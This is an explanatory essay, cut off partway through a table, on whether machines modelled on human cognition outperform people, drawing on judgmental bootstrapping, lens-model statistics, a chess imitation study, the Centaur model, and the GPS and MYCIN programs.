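# Can machines built on findings about human cognition outperform humans?

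## The claim and how it can be tested

Cognitive science is the study of how people and animals perceive, learn, remember, judge and reason, and neuroscience is the study of the nervous systems that let them do so. Engineers have borrowed from this research since at least 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of very simplified nerve cells could carry out logical operations. A more ambitious idea is that if researchers can find out how human thinking works, engineers can build it into a machine, which may then think better than the people it was modeled on.

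Machines beat people at some cognitive tasks, including chess and Go. These wins alone don't show that machines built on findings about human cognition can outperform humans, because the programmers of a machine that defeats a grandmaster may or may not have learned anything from grandmasters. Supporting the claim requires evidence that the machine won and that some finding about people helped it win.

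Both parts of the claim need fairly strict definitions. A finding about cognition is an empirical result from psychology or neuroscience, such as the finding that people can hold about four items in visual short-term memory. A machine outperforms people if it scores higher than a specified group of them on a specified task under specified conditions. "Better than doctors" doesn't meet this definition without details of which doctors were tested, what they examined, and how much time they had.

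The claim itself breaks into three steps, and it can fail at any of them.

The claim assumes that cognition consists of processes someone can describe. For example, a shopkeeper might give change for a ten-euro note by counting up from a price of 7.40: ten cents makes 7.50, fifty cents makes 8, and two euros makes 10. Anyone who watches for a minute can write the procedure down. Nobody can write down how a person recognises a friend across the street just by watching. Face recognition is also part of cognition, so the claim requires that it can be described too, by some better method than watching.

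The description also has to be good enough to build from. A grandmother might write in her bread recipe to knead until the dough feels right. The instruction is correct, and her granddaughter can follow it because she has hands and has felt dough before, but a bread factory can't. Many true statements about the mind have the same gap. An engineer can't use "people attend to what matters" until someone explains how a brain works out what matters. Reverse engineering means working out how an existing system produces its behaviour in order to rebuild it, so it has to fill these gaps.

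Finally, the machine has to do better than people because it lacks some human limit. For example, a spreadsheet that totals a year of household receipts does roughly what a patient person would do, but without the errors people make when they lose their place.

The spreadsheet also shows why the last step is poor evidence for the others, since its makers did not need a psychological theory of how people add.

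### Function, mechanism and the parts that matter

A cognitive function is what a mental capacity does, such as recognising objects. The mechanism is whatever performs that function. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch both keep time, but with almost entirely different parts. In philosophy, multiple realisability is the thesis that different mechanisms can perform the same function. Hilary Putnam made it prominent in the 1960s, arguing that pain can't be one particular state of the human brain, because an octopus can presumably be in pain too.

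The thesis both supports and weakens the case for basing machines on human cognition. If it holds, silicon can in principle do what neurons do. But if many mechanisms can do the same job, engineers have no special reason to look for the one humans use.

How much a machine has in common with a person also depends on the level at which they are compared. The vision scientist David Marr proposed three levels of analysis in a 1982 textbook, and *How cognitive science can contribute to AI* (Lampinen, 2026) explains them for AI readers. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and its broad strategy for solving it. The algorithmic level covers the procedure, meaning how the system represents information and what it does to those representations. The implementational level covers the system's physical parts. For example, a supermarket till solves the problem of addition. Its procedure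 might be to add digits from the right and carry, and its parts might be cogs or transistors. A shopper adding on paper can solve the same problem by the same procedure without sharing any of the till's physical parts.

A machine "based on human thinking" could match people at any of these levels. Matching only the problem is easy. Any chess program does so, because it is built for the same goal as a human player, which is to win the game.

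Two systems can also produce similar outputs by different procedures. Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026) describes a test of this by Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar, of York University in Canada, on image-recognition networks that scientists often call brain-like. They recorded from 288 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, while two monkeys performed 45 tasks of telling one object from another. The main set of pictures had 1,320 images of ten objects. The networks predicted the neurons' responses reasonably well, which is the usual test. Muzellec and Kar then tried the reverse, predicting activity inside the networks from the neurons' responses, and much of that activity had no counterpart in the recordings. Each monkey's responses predicted the other's, so the method itself doesn't seem to be at fault.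 Increasing a network's capacity improved its score on the usual test but worsened it on the reverse one. The sample was small, with two monkeys and one brain region, and the missing counterparts could be in cells that weren't recorded. Still, the result suggests that a good match in responses isn't enough to infer a shared mechanism.

Even if a machine copies a mechanism from human cognition, that mechanism may not contribute to its performance. The standard test is ablation, which means removing one component, running the system again, and measuring how much performance drops. This test is needed more than success stories suggest. In *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?*, Bavaresco (2026) points out that even simple models take long hours of debugging and tuning, so it is often extremely hard to tell whether a model works because of the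 brain-inspired idea or some implementation choice. Publication bias adds to the difficulty, because most brain-inspired ideas that fail are never published.

Ablation can also mislead, because removing a part may leave a smaller network with settings tuned for the larger one. A better experiment swaps the part for something similar that lacks only the property in question. Lampinen and colleagues did this with explanations, which psychologists think shape what people learn and how they generalise. They set tasks that were very hard to learn from reward alone, and found that software agents could learn them when they also had to model explanations in words. True statements with no bearing on the situation gave no such benefit, so the explanatory content mattered.

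Even a clean ablation result like this shows only that a component contributes, not where the idea for it came from. An indispensable component may owe nothing to psychology. Tracing the idea's origin requires looking at what the builders had read, and when.

### Human limits, as obstacle and as explanation

Kaj Sotala's 2017 paper, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reviews research on human expertise to assess how far machines could exceed human performance. It identifies two abilities that a machine might improve on, simulation (running a situation forward in the mind to see how it turns out) and pattern recognition (quickly seeing what kind of situation one is in). An experienced fire commander does both when she recognises a type of fire and pictures the floor giving way under her crew. A machine could in principle run longer and more detailed simulations,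 and learn its patterns from more fires than anyone sees in a career. Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits for any predictor, but concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

That is a decent argument for headroom, but a weaker one for the usefulness of findings about people. It depends only on the machine being able to simulate and recognise, and the headroom would be the same if the machine did both by means that no human expert uses.

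Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that human intelligence is shaped by people's limited time, computation and communication.

One limit on human learning is time. People have to learn to identify dangers such as tigers from few examples, and even a whole lifetime offers well under a million hours of learning. They therefore rely on strong inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. A machine's builders can often get more data instead. The language model GPT-3 learned from over 400 billion tokens, or fragments of text, which Griffiths compares to more than 5,000 years of non-stop speech. Getting more data is often easier and more successful than engineering good biases, an observation AI researchers call the bitter lesson.

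Griffiths's best example on computation is the Rubik's cube. Computers have found a solution of at most 20 moves for every scrambled position, and these solutions are stored in a huge lookup table with little structure. The fastest human solvers use methods that take around 50 moves but fit in a short booklet, with subgoals such as finishing one side first. Griffiths argues that subgoals, which look like a hallmark of intelligence, are needed when a solver lacks the computation to plan all the way to the end.

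Similarly, people cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, so they communicate through language, teaching, writing and scientific journals. Engineers can copy what one machine has learned directly into another, so such machines may not need to teach each other anything.

If Griffiths is right, many findings about cognition describe how people cope with limits. Under the original claim, machines built on these findings would outperform humans by removing those limits. But removing enough of them may also remove the problems that the findings describe how to solve.

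I don't think this sinks the claim, but it does narrow it.

Griffiths identifies settings where machines have limits similar to those people have. Particle physicists and cosmologists have very little data for some questions, software that adapts to a new user has to learn quickly or lose the user, and systems for driving or healthcare must respond under time pressure. Human strategies should be worth copying in these settings. A machine might also follow a human procedure without the lapses of attention. Griffiths offers a theoretical argument and no experiment, so its value lies in predicting where borrowing from human cognition should help.

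### Has neuroscience driven AI?

Researchers disagree about how much AI has borrowed from the study of the brain. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and colleagues wrote that a better understanding of biological brains could play a vital part in building intelligent machines. In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), Zador, Escola and colleagues went further and called neuroscience "an essential driver" of progress in AI. Their examples of its influence range from the basic layout of the modern computer, for which John von Neumann drew on the little that was known about the brain in the 1940s, to image-recognition networks and learning from reward.

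The 27 signatories were asking for research money, but they conceded that the guidance AI still takes from neuroscience often rests on decades-old findings, and that exchange between the fields has become far less common. They regard this as a missed opportunity and propose an "embodied Turing test" as a remedy. In this test, for example, an artificial beaver would have to build a dam as a real one does. A machine that passed would match an animal, which falls short of outperforming people.

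Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, looked at the same history and concluded that ideas had mostly flowed the other way, from AI to neuroscience. He examines the two best-known cases of AI borrowing from neuroscience, image-recognition networks and reinforcement learning, and finds that the inspiration was real but loose in both. He argues more generally that scientists can't read principles directly from recordings of neurons. They need some idea of what to look for, and in neurobiology that idea has usually come from other fields. For example, neuroscientists took their models of efficient coding from information theory and their models of memory from statistical mechanics.

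Gershman accepts that nobody could transfer every detail of a brain, so inspiration is always loose. But he says the word "inspiration" risks meaning nothing unless someone can say which details to transfer, and he thinks nobody can do that without already having a computational framework. Zador and colleagues describe choosing the details that matter as their programme's greatest challenge, so the two sides disagree less than their headline claims suggest. Gershman's argument, if sound, shows that findings about brains are not enough by themselves, but a finding might still prompt an engineer with the right framework to try something they would otherwise have passed over.

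He instead recommends looking for convergence, where engineers propose an algorithm, neuroscientists independently find evidence of it in the brain, and the engineers take this as a sign that they are on the right track. He calls convergence a weaker guide that is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm. This approach also changes the role of neuroscience, because the finding comes after engineers have invented the algorithm.

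Energy may be an exception. Zador and colleagues estimate that the brain uses about 20 watts and that training GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a brain for more than 5,000 years. Gershman once jokingly suggested that the directors of a new institute at Harvard restrict its computing budget to the wattage of a light bulb if they really wanted biologically inspired AI, but they didn't. His suggestion fits Griffiths's argument, since the brain's solutions become interesting again when a machine has the brain's limits.

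Lampinen, who came to AI from cognitive science, has a different view from both camps. He has found the field's methods (running careful experiments, checking for confounds, and reducing a phenomenon to its simplest form) more useful than its specific discoveries. His colleague Stephanie Chan, for instance, used findings about language to explain why existing language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in their input without being specifically trained to do so. Linguists already knew that a few words are very common while most are rare, and that a rare word, once used, tends to recur soon in the same document. Chan built artificial datasets with and without these properties, trained models on them from scratch, and found that the two properties together were enough to produce the ability.

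Lampinen also doubts that laboratory results will carry over to large systems. In *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, he argues that the best solution to a toy problem may not be the best one at scale, particularly when a researcher has designed the problem to suit a favourite theory. A reader objected in a comment that people in psychology experiments already have a lifetime of rich experience, so even an artificial task tests a solution that a brain reached at scale. That seems a fair defence of the experiments as evidence about people, but it doesn't show that a model built to fit one experiment will work for anything else.

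Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra used a citation analysis to measure borrowing between neuroscience and AI, which he presented in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026). He found that the connection is real and growing, but narrow. Neuroscience mostly borrows tools from AI, and much of what AI borrows from neuroscience is classical concepts, which fits the concession about decades-old findings. Duarte judges that AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating principles".

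Two commentaries in The Transmitter objected. One proposed tracing influence through the people who carried ideas between the fields, since citation graphs may miss it. This is a good point, because an engineer who trained in a neuroscience laboratory can use what she learned there without citing it. Citation graphs can also overstate influence, as when a paper mentions the brain in its introduction but makes no use of it. The other commentary pointed to the rising absolute number of neuro-inspired AI papers, and to design choices in current systems that parallel supposed properties of the brain. These parallels are weak evidence of borrowing, because independent work could arrive at the same designs. Even an accurate citation count cannot show that a borrowed idea made a machine better than people.

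### Five questions for any case

That leaves individual cases, and the same five questions apply to each of them.

1. Which finding about cognition did the builders use? "The brain" is not an answer. An experimental result is, or a documented regularity in how people behave.
2. How faithfully did they use it? They may have copied a procedure in detail, or taken over a general idea and changed everything else, or noticed the resemblance only afterwards.
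3. What does ablation show? If the machine does as well without the borrowed part, the finding may have helped its builders think, but it doesn't explain the machine's performance.
4. Did the machine beat people, and if so which people, on what task and under what conditions?
5. What gave it the advantage? The borrowed finding is one candidate. Others are more data, more computation, perfect consistency, and the ability to copy what one machine has learned into another.

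The experiments with explanations do well on the early questions. They loosely apply a recognisable finding, and the controls show that explanatory content made a difference. But they compared agents only with other agents, so they don't test whether machines outperform people, and there is not yet an advantage over people to explain.

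## Models fitted to people's judgements

By the 1960s psychologists were testing people against a simple machine, a formula short enough to work out by hand. In a method called judgmental bootstrapping, they asked an expert to judge a set of cases, fitted a formula to the judgements, and then used the formula in the expert's place. The formula is often more accurate than the expert, which is surprising because its weights come entirely from the expert's own answers.

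In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) traces the idea of fitting formulas to people's judgements to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later vice president of the United States. Wallace suggested using such formulas to analyse how a corn judge decides. Unlike expert systems, which are programs that apply rules experts have stated, this method doesn't require the judge to explain her decisions.

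### How a copy can beat the original

Suppose a university wants to copy an admissions officer's judgement. It gives her 200 old applications, each reduced to three numbers: a test score, a grade average and a rating of the applicant's college. She rates each applicant from 1 to 5. Linear regression, a standard statistical method, then finds a weight for each number so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to her ratings. The resulting formula is the model of the judge. The university then uses it instead of her to rate new applicants.

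The method never required knowing how well the students eventually did. This makes it useful to the many organisations that have plenty of past judgements but few reliable outcomes. Organisations that do have outcomes can fit a formula directly to those.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, explained why a formula fitted to a person's judgements can be more accurate than the person. Judges get bored, tired and ill, so they give different answers to identical cases. If the officer rates an application 4 on Monday and 2 on Friday, at least one of those ratings departs from her own standards. The formula gives the same rating both times. But she may also have noticed that poor grades matter less in applicants with outstanding test scores, and a formula that only adds can't express that. The formula is more accurate than the officer if removing her inconsistency improves accuracy more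 than losing such insights reduces it.

The lens model equation puts numbers on this trade. The name comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who pictured people as seeing whatever they want to judge through a set of cues, as if through a lens. In the form that Ledyard Tucker gave it in 1964, the equation is:

accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Every quantity in it is a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

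- Accuracy is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the actual outcomes.
- Re (e for environment) is how well the best linear formula predicts the outcomes from the cues.
- Rs (s for subject) is how well a linear formula predicts the judge's ratings from the same cues.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas. It is high when the judge weights the cues roughly as the outcomes require.
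- C is the correlation between what the two formulas miss. It is positive when the judge tends to depart from her own formula in the right direction.

When the formula replaces the judge, Rs becomes 1 because a linear formula predicts its own output perfectly. The second term is then zero, so the formula's accuracy is G·Re.

A judge with G = 0.8, Re = 0.7, Rs = 0.7 and C = 0 has an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.39. The model fitted to her judgements has an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. The best formula fitted to the outcomes has G = 1 and an accuracy of 0.70. To match her model, the judge would need a C of about 0.33, which means that her departures from it would have to contain a good deal of information about the outcomes.

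Rs measures how well a linear formula predicts a person's judgements, so someone who applies a complicated rule with perfect consistency also gets an Rs below 1. A low Rs can mean that the person judges inconsistently, uses a rule the linear formula doesn't capture, or both.

### Clinicians, admissions committees and loan officers

Goldberg tested the method on 29 clinical psychologists. Each read the personality profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. A profile had 11 scores from a questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. The task seemed poorly suited to a formula that only adds scores together, because clinicians believed the diagnosis depended on the pattern of the whole profile.

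The typical clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. Of the 29 models, 86% were more accurate than the clinician whose ratings they were fitted to, and no clinician was much more accurate than his or her model. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the clinicians in 72% of the comparisons, so their advantage didn't come only from being tested on the cases used to build them.

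Goldberg's averages for the typical clinician (G = 0.68, Re = 0.46, Rs = 0.77 and C = 0.08) show where that small gain came from. By the equation, the model gains about 0.07 from perfect consistency and loses about 0.05 from dropping C. The clinicians had some insight that the formulas discarded, but it raised their accuracy slightly less than their inconsistency lowered it. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a later reanalysis of these judgements, found that nonlinear models fitted them better than the linear one, so some of what Goldberg's formulas discarded probably followed a rule and was not noise.

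A gain of 0.03 is small. A simple formula based on actual diagnoses reached 0.44 by adding three of the scores and subtracting two, while the best clinician reached 0.39.

Dawes studied a committee that chose graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. The university's faculty later rated 111 of the admitted students. The committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's, compared with 0.25 for a model of the committee and 0.38 for a regression formula that used test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. The committee's correlation is based on 23 students, because its rating scale changed slightly from year to year, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

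Dawes knew of one published case in which models fitted to people's judgements failed to outperform those people. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to pick out which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the models fitted to their judgements classified 72% correctly. Goldberg noticed that several of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions. When he rescaled those ratios before fitting the models, 72% of the models beat their officers. Even so, the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, which was better than the average officer.

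In their 2007 working paper *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth pooled results from 259 task environments in 78 papers. Mean accuracy was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for the models fitted to their judgements. The published version (2008) covers 249 environments from 86 papers.

In the working paper, models beat novices by 0.11 but experts by only 0.01, so the average overstates their advantage over experts. The experts' C averaged 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices, which means that experts more often had good reason to depart from their formula. Bootstrapping also helped more when outcomes were predictable, when judges were inconsistent, and when the experimenter gave judges the cues instead of leaving them to find or infer the cues themselves.

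Most of these environments were laboratory tasks, and the model's accuracy was calculated as G·Re from each study's own data, not tested on new cases. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* adds that earlier meta-analyses hadn't properly corrected for measurement error and other artefacts of study design, which may have biased their estimates. The direction of the average result seems more reliable than its size.

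### Random weights

Dawes saw that a model of a judge outperforming the judge doesn't prove that it has extracted her knowledge and left out the noise. Any fixed formula is perfectly consistent, so the model should also have to beat formulas that aren't based on her judgements.

He and Bernard Corrigan therefore built formulas with random weights. They put all the cues on a common scale and fixed the direction of each in advance, so that better grades always counted in an applicant's favour. Then they drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times for each of five studies. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows the average correlations Dawes reports between the predictions and the true outcome.

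| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's clinicians) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Artificial values given to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

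On average, random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights beat both in every study.

If every weight in a formula has the right sign, changing the sizes of the weights makes little difference to how the formula ranks people. Suppose one college counts grades twice as heavily as test scores, and another does the opposite. Even if grades and test scores are uncorrelated, the two colleges' totals correlate at 0.80.

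Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the exercise with 847 candidates for management jobs in three datasets, one from a financial company and two from a food retailer. Psychologists with doctorates had scored each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then combined the scores into an overall rating. These overall ratings had correlations of 0.17, 0.16 and 0.13 with supervisors' later ratings of job performance. The researchers also combined the scores using random weights, with the same weights for every candidate in a dataset. Over 10,000 draws of weights for each dataset, the correlations averaged 0.18, 0.34 and 0.24. The random weights predicted performance better than the experts in 76.8% of draws for the financial company and in every draw for both retailer datasets.

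In a second simulation, Yu and Kuncel drew new random weights for each candidate. Average accuracy fell to 0.09, 0.16 and 0.12 in the three samples. The experts always beat this method at the financial company, but lost to it in 8.5% and 22.2% of the draws in the other two samples. Their judgements were therefore better than random weighting, though only barely in one sample.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts. Each dataset pools the judgements of between 23 and 30 assessors, so if one assessor was more generous than another, the difference counts as inconsistency in the whole group.

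These results amount to a swap experiment like the one Lampinen's group ran on explanations. Researchers replaced the judge's own weights with weights that shared only their direction, and lost little or no accuracy. So knowing how a particular expert weighs the evidence contributed almost nothing to the machine's advantage. The finding that people are inconsistent can explain why the judges lose, but an engineer could outperform them by adding up the scores without knowing about that finding.

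The formulas still relied on people to choose what to add up. People had decided that grades and test scores were relevant and which way each should count. In the hiring data, they had also produced the seven scores that the random formulas combined. Dawes describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors identified useful features but combined them poorly. They examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features they saw, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients survived, but a regression formula that used the coded features did.

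### A chess program that outplayed its teachers

A neural network can also remove the same noise without anyone fitting a formula to any individual. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed this with networks that imitate chess players.

They took human games from Lichess, a free chess website, and trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They didn't give the networks a view of the board, the rules, or any information about which moves were good. They trained each network only on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, all well below the ratings of strong club players.

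A network of this kind assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At a temperature of 1, it picks each continuation with its assigned probability. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable one.

Suppose 40 of 100 players find the good move in a position, and the other 60 make six different blunders, ten players to each. At temperature 1, a network that imitates them perfectly plays the good move 40% of the time. At a temperature near 0, it plays the good move every time, because more players chose that move than any other.

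Zhang and colleagues proved that exact imitation can't beat the best of the people imitated, at least in a simplified setting where each of k experts supplies an equal share of the answers. The imitator's average score is then the average of the experts' scores:

R(imitator) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

The average of the experts' scores can't exceed the best expert's score. Lowering the temperature gets around this limit only if always choosing the most popular answer scores higher than the best single expert. This condition provably holds for one expert who plays perfectly apart from random slips, and for a group whose members are each reliable in a different area and guess elsewhere.

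The chess results were mostly as expected. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The improvement came largely from a few positions. In the weakest network's games, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. You would expect this if weak players mostly choose reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders.

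Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because the players it learned from made errors that were too alike. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes alone don't explain the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. Their finding that the stronger players' moves varied less in common positions supports this explanation. But they compared only three sets of games, and could measure variety only in positions that many players had reached, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. The explanation is plausible and fits their theory, but the evidence for it is weak.

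The networks also never played the people they had learned from. Each network's rating comes from 300 games against Stockfish, a conventional chess program, set to three levels of strength. Stockfish's rating at each level came from games against programs that imitate humans. "Outperform" here means having a higher estimated rating than any player in the training data, on the same website's scale.

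Goldberg had already found that averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians raised accuracy from the typical clinician's 0.28 to 0.35. A model of this average did not improve on it, scoring 0.33, because averaging had removed most of the noise. The average was still less accurate than the best clinician, who scored 0.39, whereas two of the chess networks outperformed all of their teachers. One possible reason is that the clinicians shared some mistaken beliefs about the questionnaire, which neither averaging nor modelling would remove.

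Zhang and colleagues say their findings offer no evidence of a model producing solutions that a human expert couldn't devise. AlphaGo also started from human games, but it then improved by playing against itself, which is a different source of strength.

### Centaur, a model meant to stay human

Other researchers fit models to people with the opposite aim of reproducing human behaviour, including its mistakes. The most ambitious attempt is by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), whose paper *Centaur* was published in *Nature* in 2025. They collected records of 160 psychology experiments, written out in ordinary language, into a dataset called Psych-101. It contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in tasks such as gambling, memory and learning.

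They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model from Meta, by continuing its training on this narrower material. They used QLoRA, a method that reduces the computing resources needed by leaving the original network's 70 billion parameters unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people whose data was left out of its training better than existing psychological models did. It also predicted choices well in some experiments whose cover story or structure they had changed.

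Centaur's predictions are impressive, but it's less clear what we can learn from them about the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to treating the match in behaviour as a sign that Centaur and people share underlying mechanisms, and argues that anyone judging a fine-tuned model needs to look carefully at its training data.

A model may predict well by using a shortcut, which is one reason to examine how it makes its predictions. In many gambling experiments, each person makes dozens of choices in a row and tends to repeat earlier ones. A network could therefore predict the next choice quite well from the previous ones while making little use of the instructions or the prizes. Researchers can test for this by ablation, such as removing the instructions. If the predictions stay about as good, Centaur wasn't relying on the instructions, even if the participants were.

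The other complaint is that Centaur explains nothing. A psychologist who wants to know why people avoid a risky bet learns little by replacing a brain she doesn't understand with a network of 70 billion parameters that she doesn't understand either. According to the critique, Centaur's developers see a model that can predict and simulate behaviour across all domains as a crucial step towards a unified theory of cognition. Centaur could be useful as a step. If it predicts a choice that the standard theory gets wrong, there is a regularity to explain, and the network can be easier to experiment on than people.

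Psychologists had a smaller version of this dispute in the 1960s. Paul Hoffman called the linear models of judges "paramorphic", meaning that they simulate a judgement but are not meant to describe the process behind it. Goldberg had no doubt that the models predicted what clinicians would say, but he thought it was probably inappropriate to use them to explain how clinicians think. Nonlinear models later fitted the same clinicians' judgements better, which suggests that his caution was justified.

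Centaur and the chess networks both learned by predicting what a person would do next, but researchers use and score them differently. If 30% of participants take a bad bet, a good model of people should give that bet a probability of 30%, while a machine meant to win should never take it. The proof by Zhang and colleagues suggests that a perfect version of Centaur, choosing at temperature 1, would earn about what its participants earned on average.

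Turning the temperature down might make the model a better gambler but a worse model of people. Even then, it would help only where people's errors are spread across different answers. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost 1.10 together, the bat costs 1.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The answer is 0.05, but many people say 0.10. If most people in the training data made this mistake, a model that always gave the most popular answer would get the puzzle wrong every time.

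## Programs written from theories of human thinking

From the mid-1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to find out which steps people go through when they solve a problem, so that they could write programs that go through the same steps. They wanted these programs to describe how people reach their answers, which a formula fitted to an admissions officer's ratings doesn't do.

Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw (1958) argued that simple processes, suitably organised, produce human problem solving. The processes were familiar, such as searching for possible solutions and evaluating partial ones. Their new contribution was to show in detail how a program made of these processes could solve real problems.

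### Thinking aloud and the General Problem Solver

Much of the evidence came from protocol analysis, in which a researcher asks someone to think aloud while attempting a problem, transcribes the words, and infers what the person knew at each moment and what they did next. Waterman and Newell later tried to automate the method with a program that tracked a person's changing knowledge from what they said.

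People working on logic puzzles often compared what they had with what they wanted, picked a difference, and looked for a permitted move that would remove it. Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis and made it the core of the General Problem Solver (GPS) in the late 1950s. If GPS couldn't yet apply a useful move, it set a subgoal of making that move possible.

*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a reference page on instructional design, includes a small logic problem for the program, GPS. In ordinary words, GPS might start from "the light is on, and if Ann isn't home then Ben is" and have to reach "Ben or Ann is home, and the light is on".

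1. The two halves are in the wrong order. GPS has a rule for swapping them, which gives "if Ann isn't home then Ben is, and the light is on".
2. The second half now matches, but the first has an "if" where the goal has an "or". Another rule allows GPS to replace "if not A then B" with "A or B". It gets "Ann or Ben is home, and the light is on".
3. Only the order of the names is wrong. GPS swaps them, finds no remaining difference, and stops.

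For every new kind of problem, somebody had to give GPS the permitted moves, the differences from the goal that mattered, and a table of which moves reduced each difference. By 1969 it had worked on eleven kinds of task, mostly puzzles. Larger problems have too many possible sequences of moves to try them all. With ten possible moves at each step, there are ten billion sequences of ten moves. The table helps only if the moves it suggests are usually right, and sometimes the right move at first increases the distance to the goal, as when you have to carry a sofa back down the hall and turn it round to get it into a room.

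The General Problem Solver (GPS) closely imitated how people solve problems, but it mostly solved puzzles that people could already solve. Simon still wrote in 1991 that how people solve problems "is no great mystery", because researchers knew enough to write programs that solved them in a similar way. Anderson (1993) also defended means-ends analysis as central to human thought, though he believed an inability to deal with variability had held back the research.

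### How a MYCIN rule works

By the 1970s some AI researchers had concluded that a specialist's advantage comes mostly from what she knows about her field. They began building expert systems, which needed someone to draw out the specialist's knowledge and put it into a program. Edward Feigenbaum named this work knowledge engineering, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*.

In the early 1970s, a team at Stanford University began work on MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on antibiotics for severe infections. According to van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, a specialist stated a piece of medical knowledge in English and a programmer turned it into an if-then rule. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* reports that the program had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

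Under one rule, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is "suggestive evidence" that it is a bacteroides. The rule has a certainty factor of 0.6, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The team added these factors because the specialists kept saying that a finding "suggests" or "lends credence to" a conclusion.

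Suppose the laboratory is certain about the stain (1.0), fairly sure of the shape (0.9) and a little less sure about oxygen (0.8). MYCIN takes the lowest of the three, 0.8, and multiplies it by the rule's 0.6 to get 0.48. If a second rule supports the same conclusion with a strength of 0.4, MYCIN combines the two:

X + Y(1 − X) = 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.52 ≈ 0.69

The second rule closes 40% of the gap between 0.48 and complete certainty.

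MYCIN works backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It collects every rule that draws a conclusion about the organism's identity. If one of those rules depends on an unknown fact, establishing that fact becomes a new goal, much as in GPS. When its rules can't supply the answer, MYCIN prompts the physician for it. A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions.

The exact certainty factors mattered little. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes an experiment in which William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases with the factors rounded to increasingly coarse scales. When they rounded to the nearest 0.2, the recommended drugs didn't change in any case. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases but the drugs changed in only three, probably because one drug often covers several organisms. As with the randomly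 weighted formulas, getting the experts' numbers right contributed less than knowing whether each piece of evidence counted for or against a conclusion.

### MYCIN against the physicians

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis, chosen by a physician unfamiliar with its methods. MYCIN, five specialists from Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same written summaries. The humans had no time limit and could use textbooks. The researchers then added the treatment each patient had received and sent all the prescriptions to eight specialists elsewhere, who didn't know that one prescriber was a program.

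| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 55.5% on average (42.5% to 62.5%) | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 60% | 1 |
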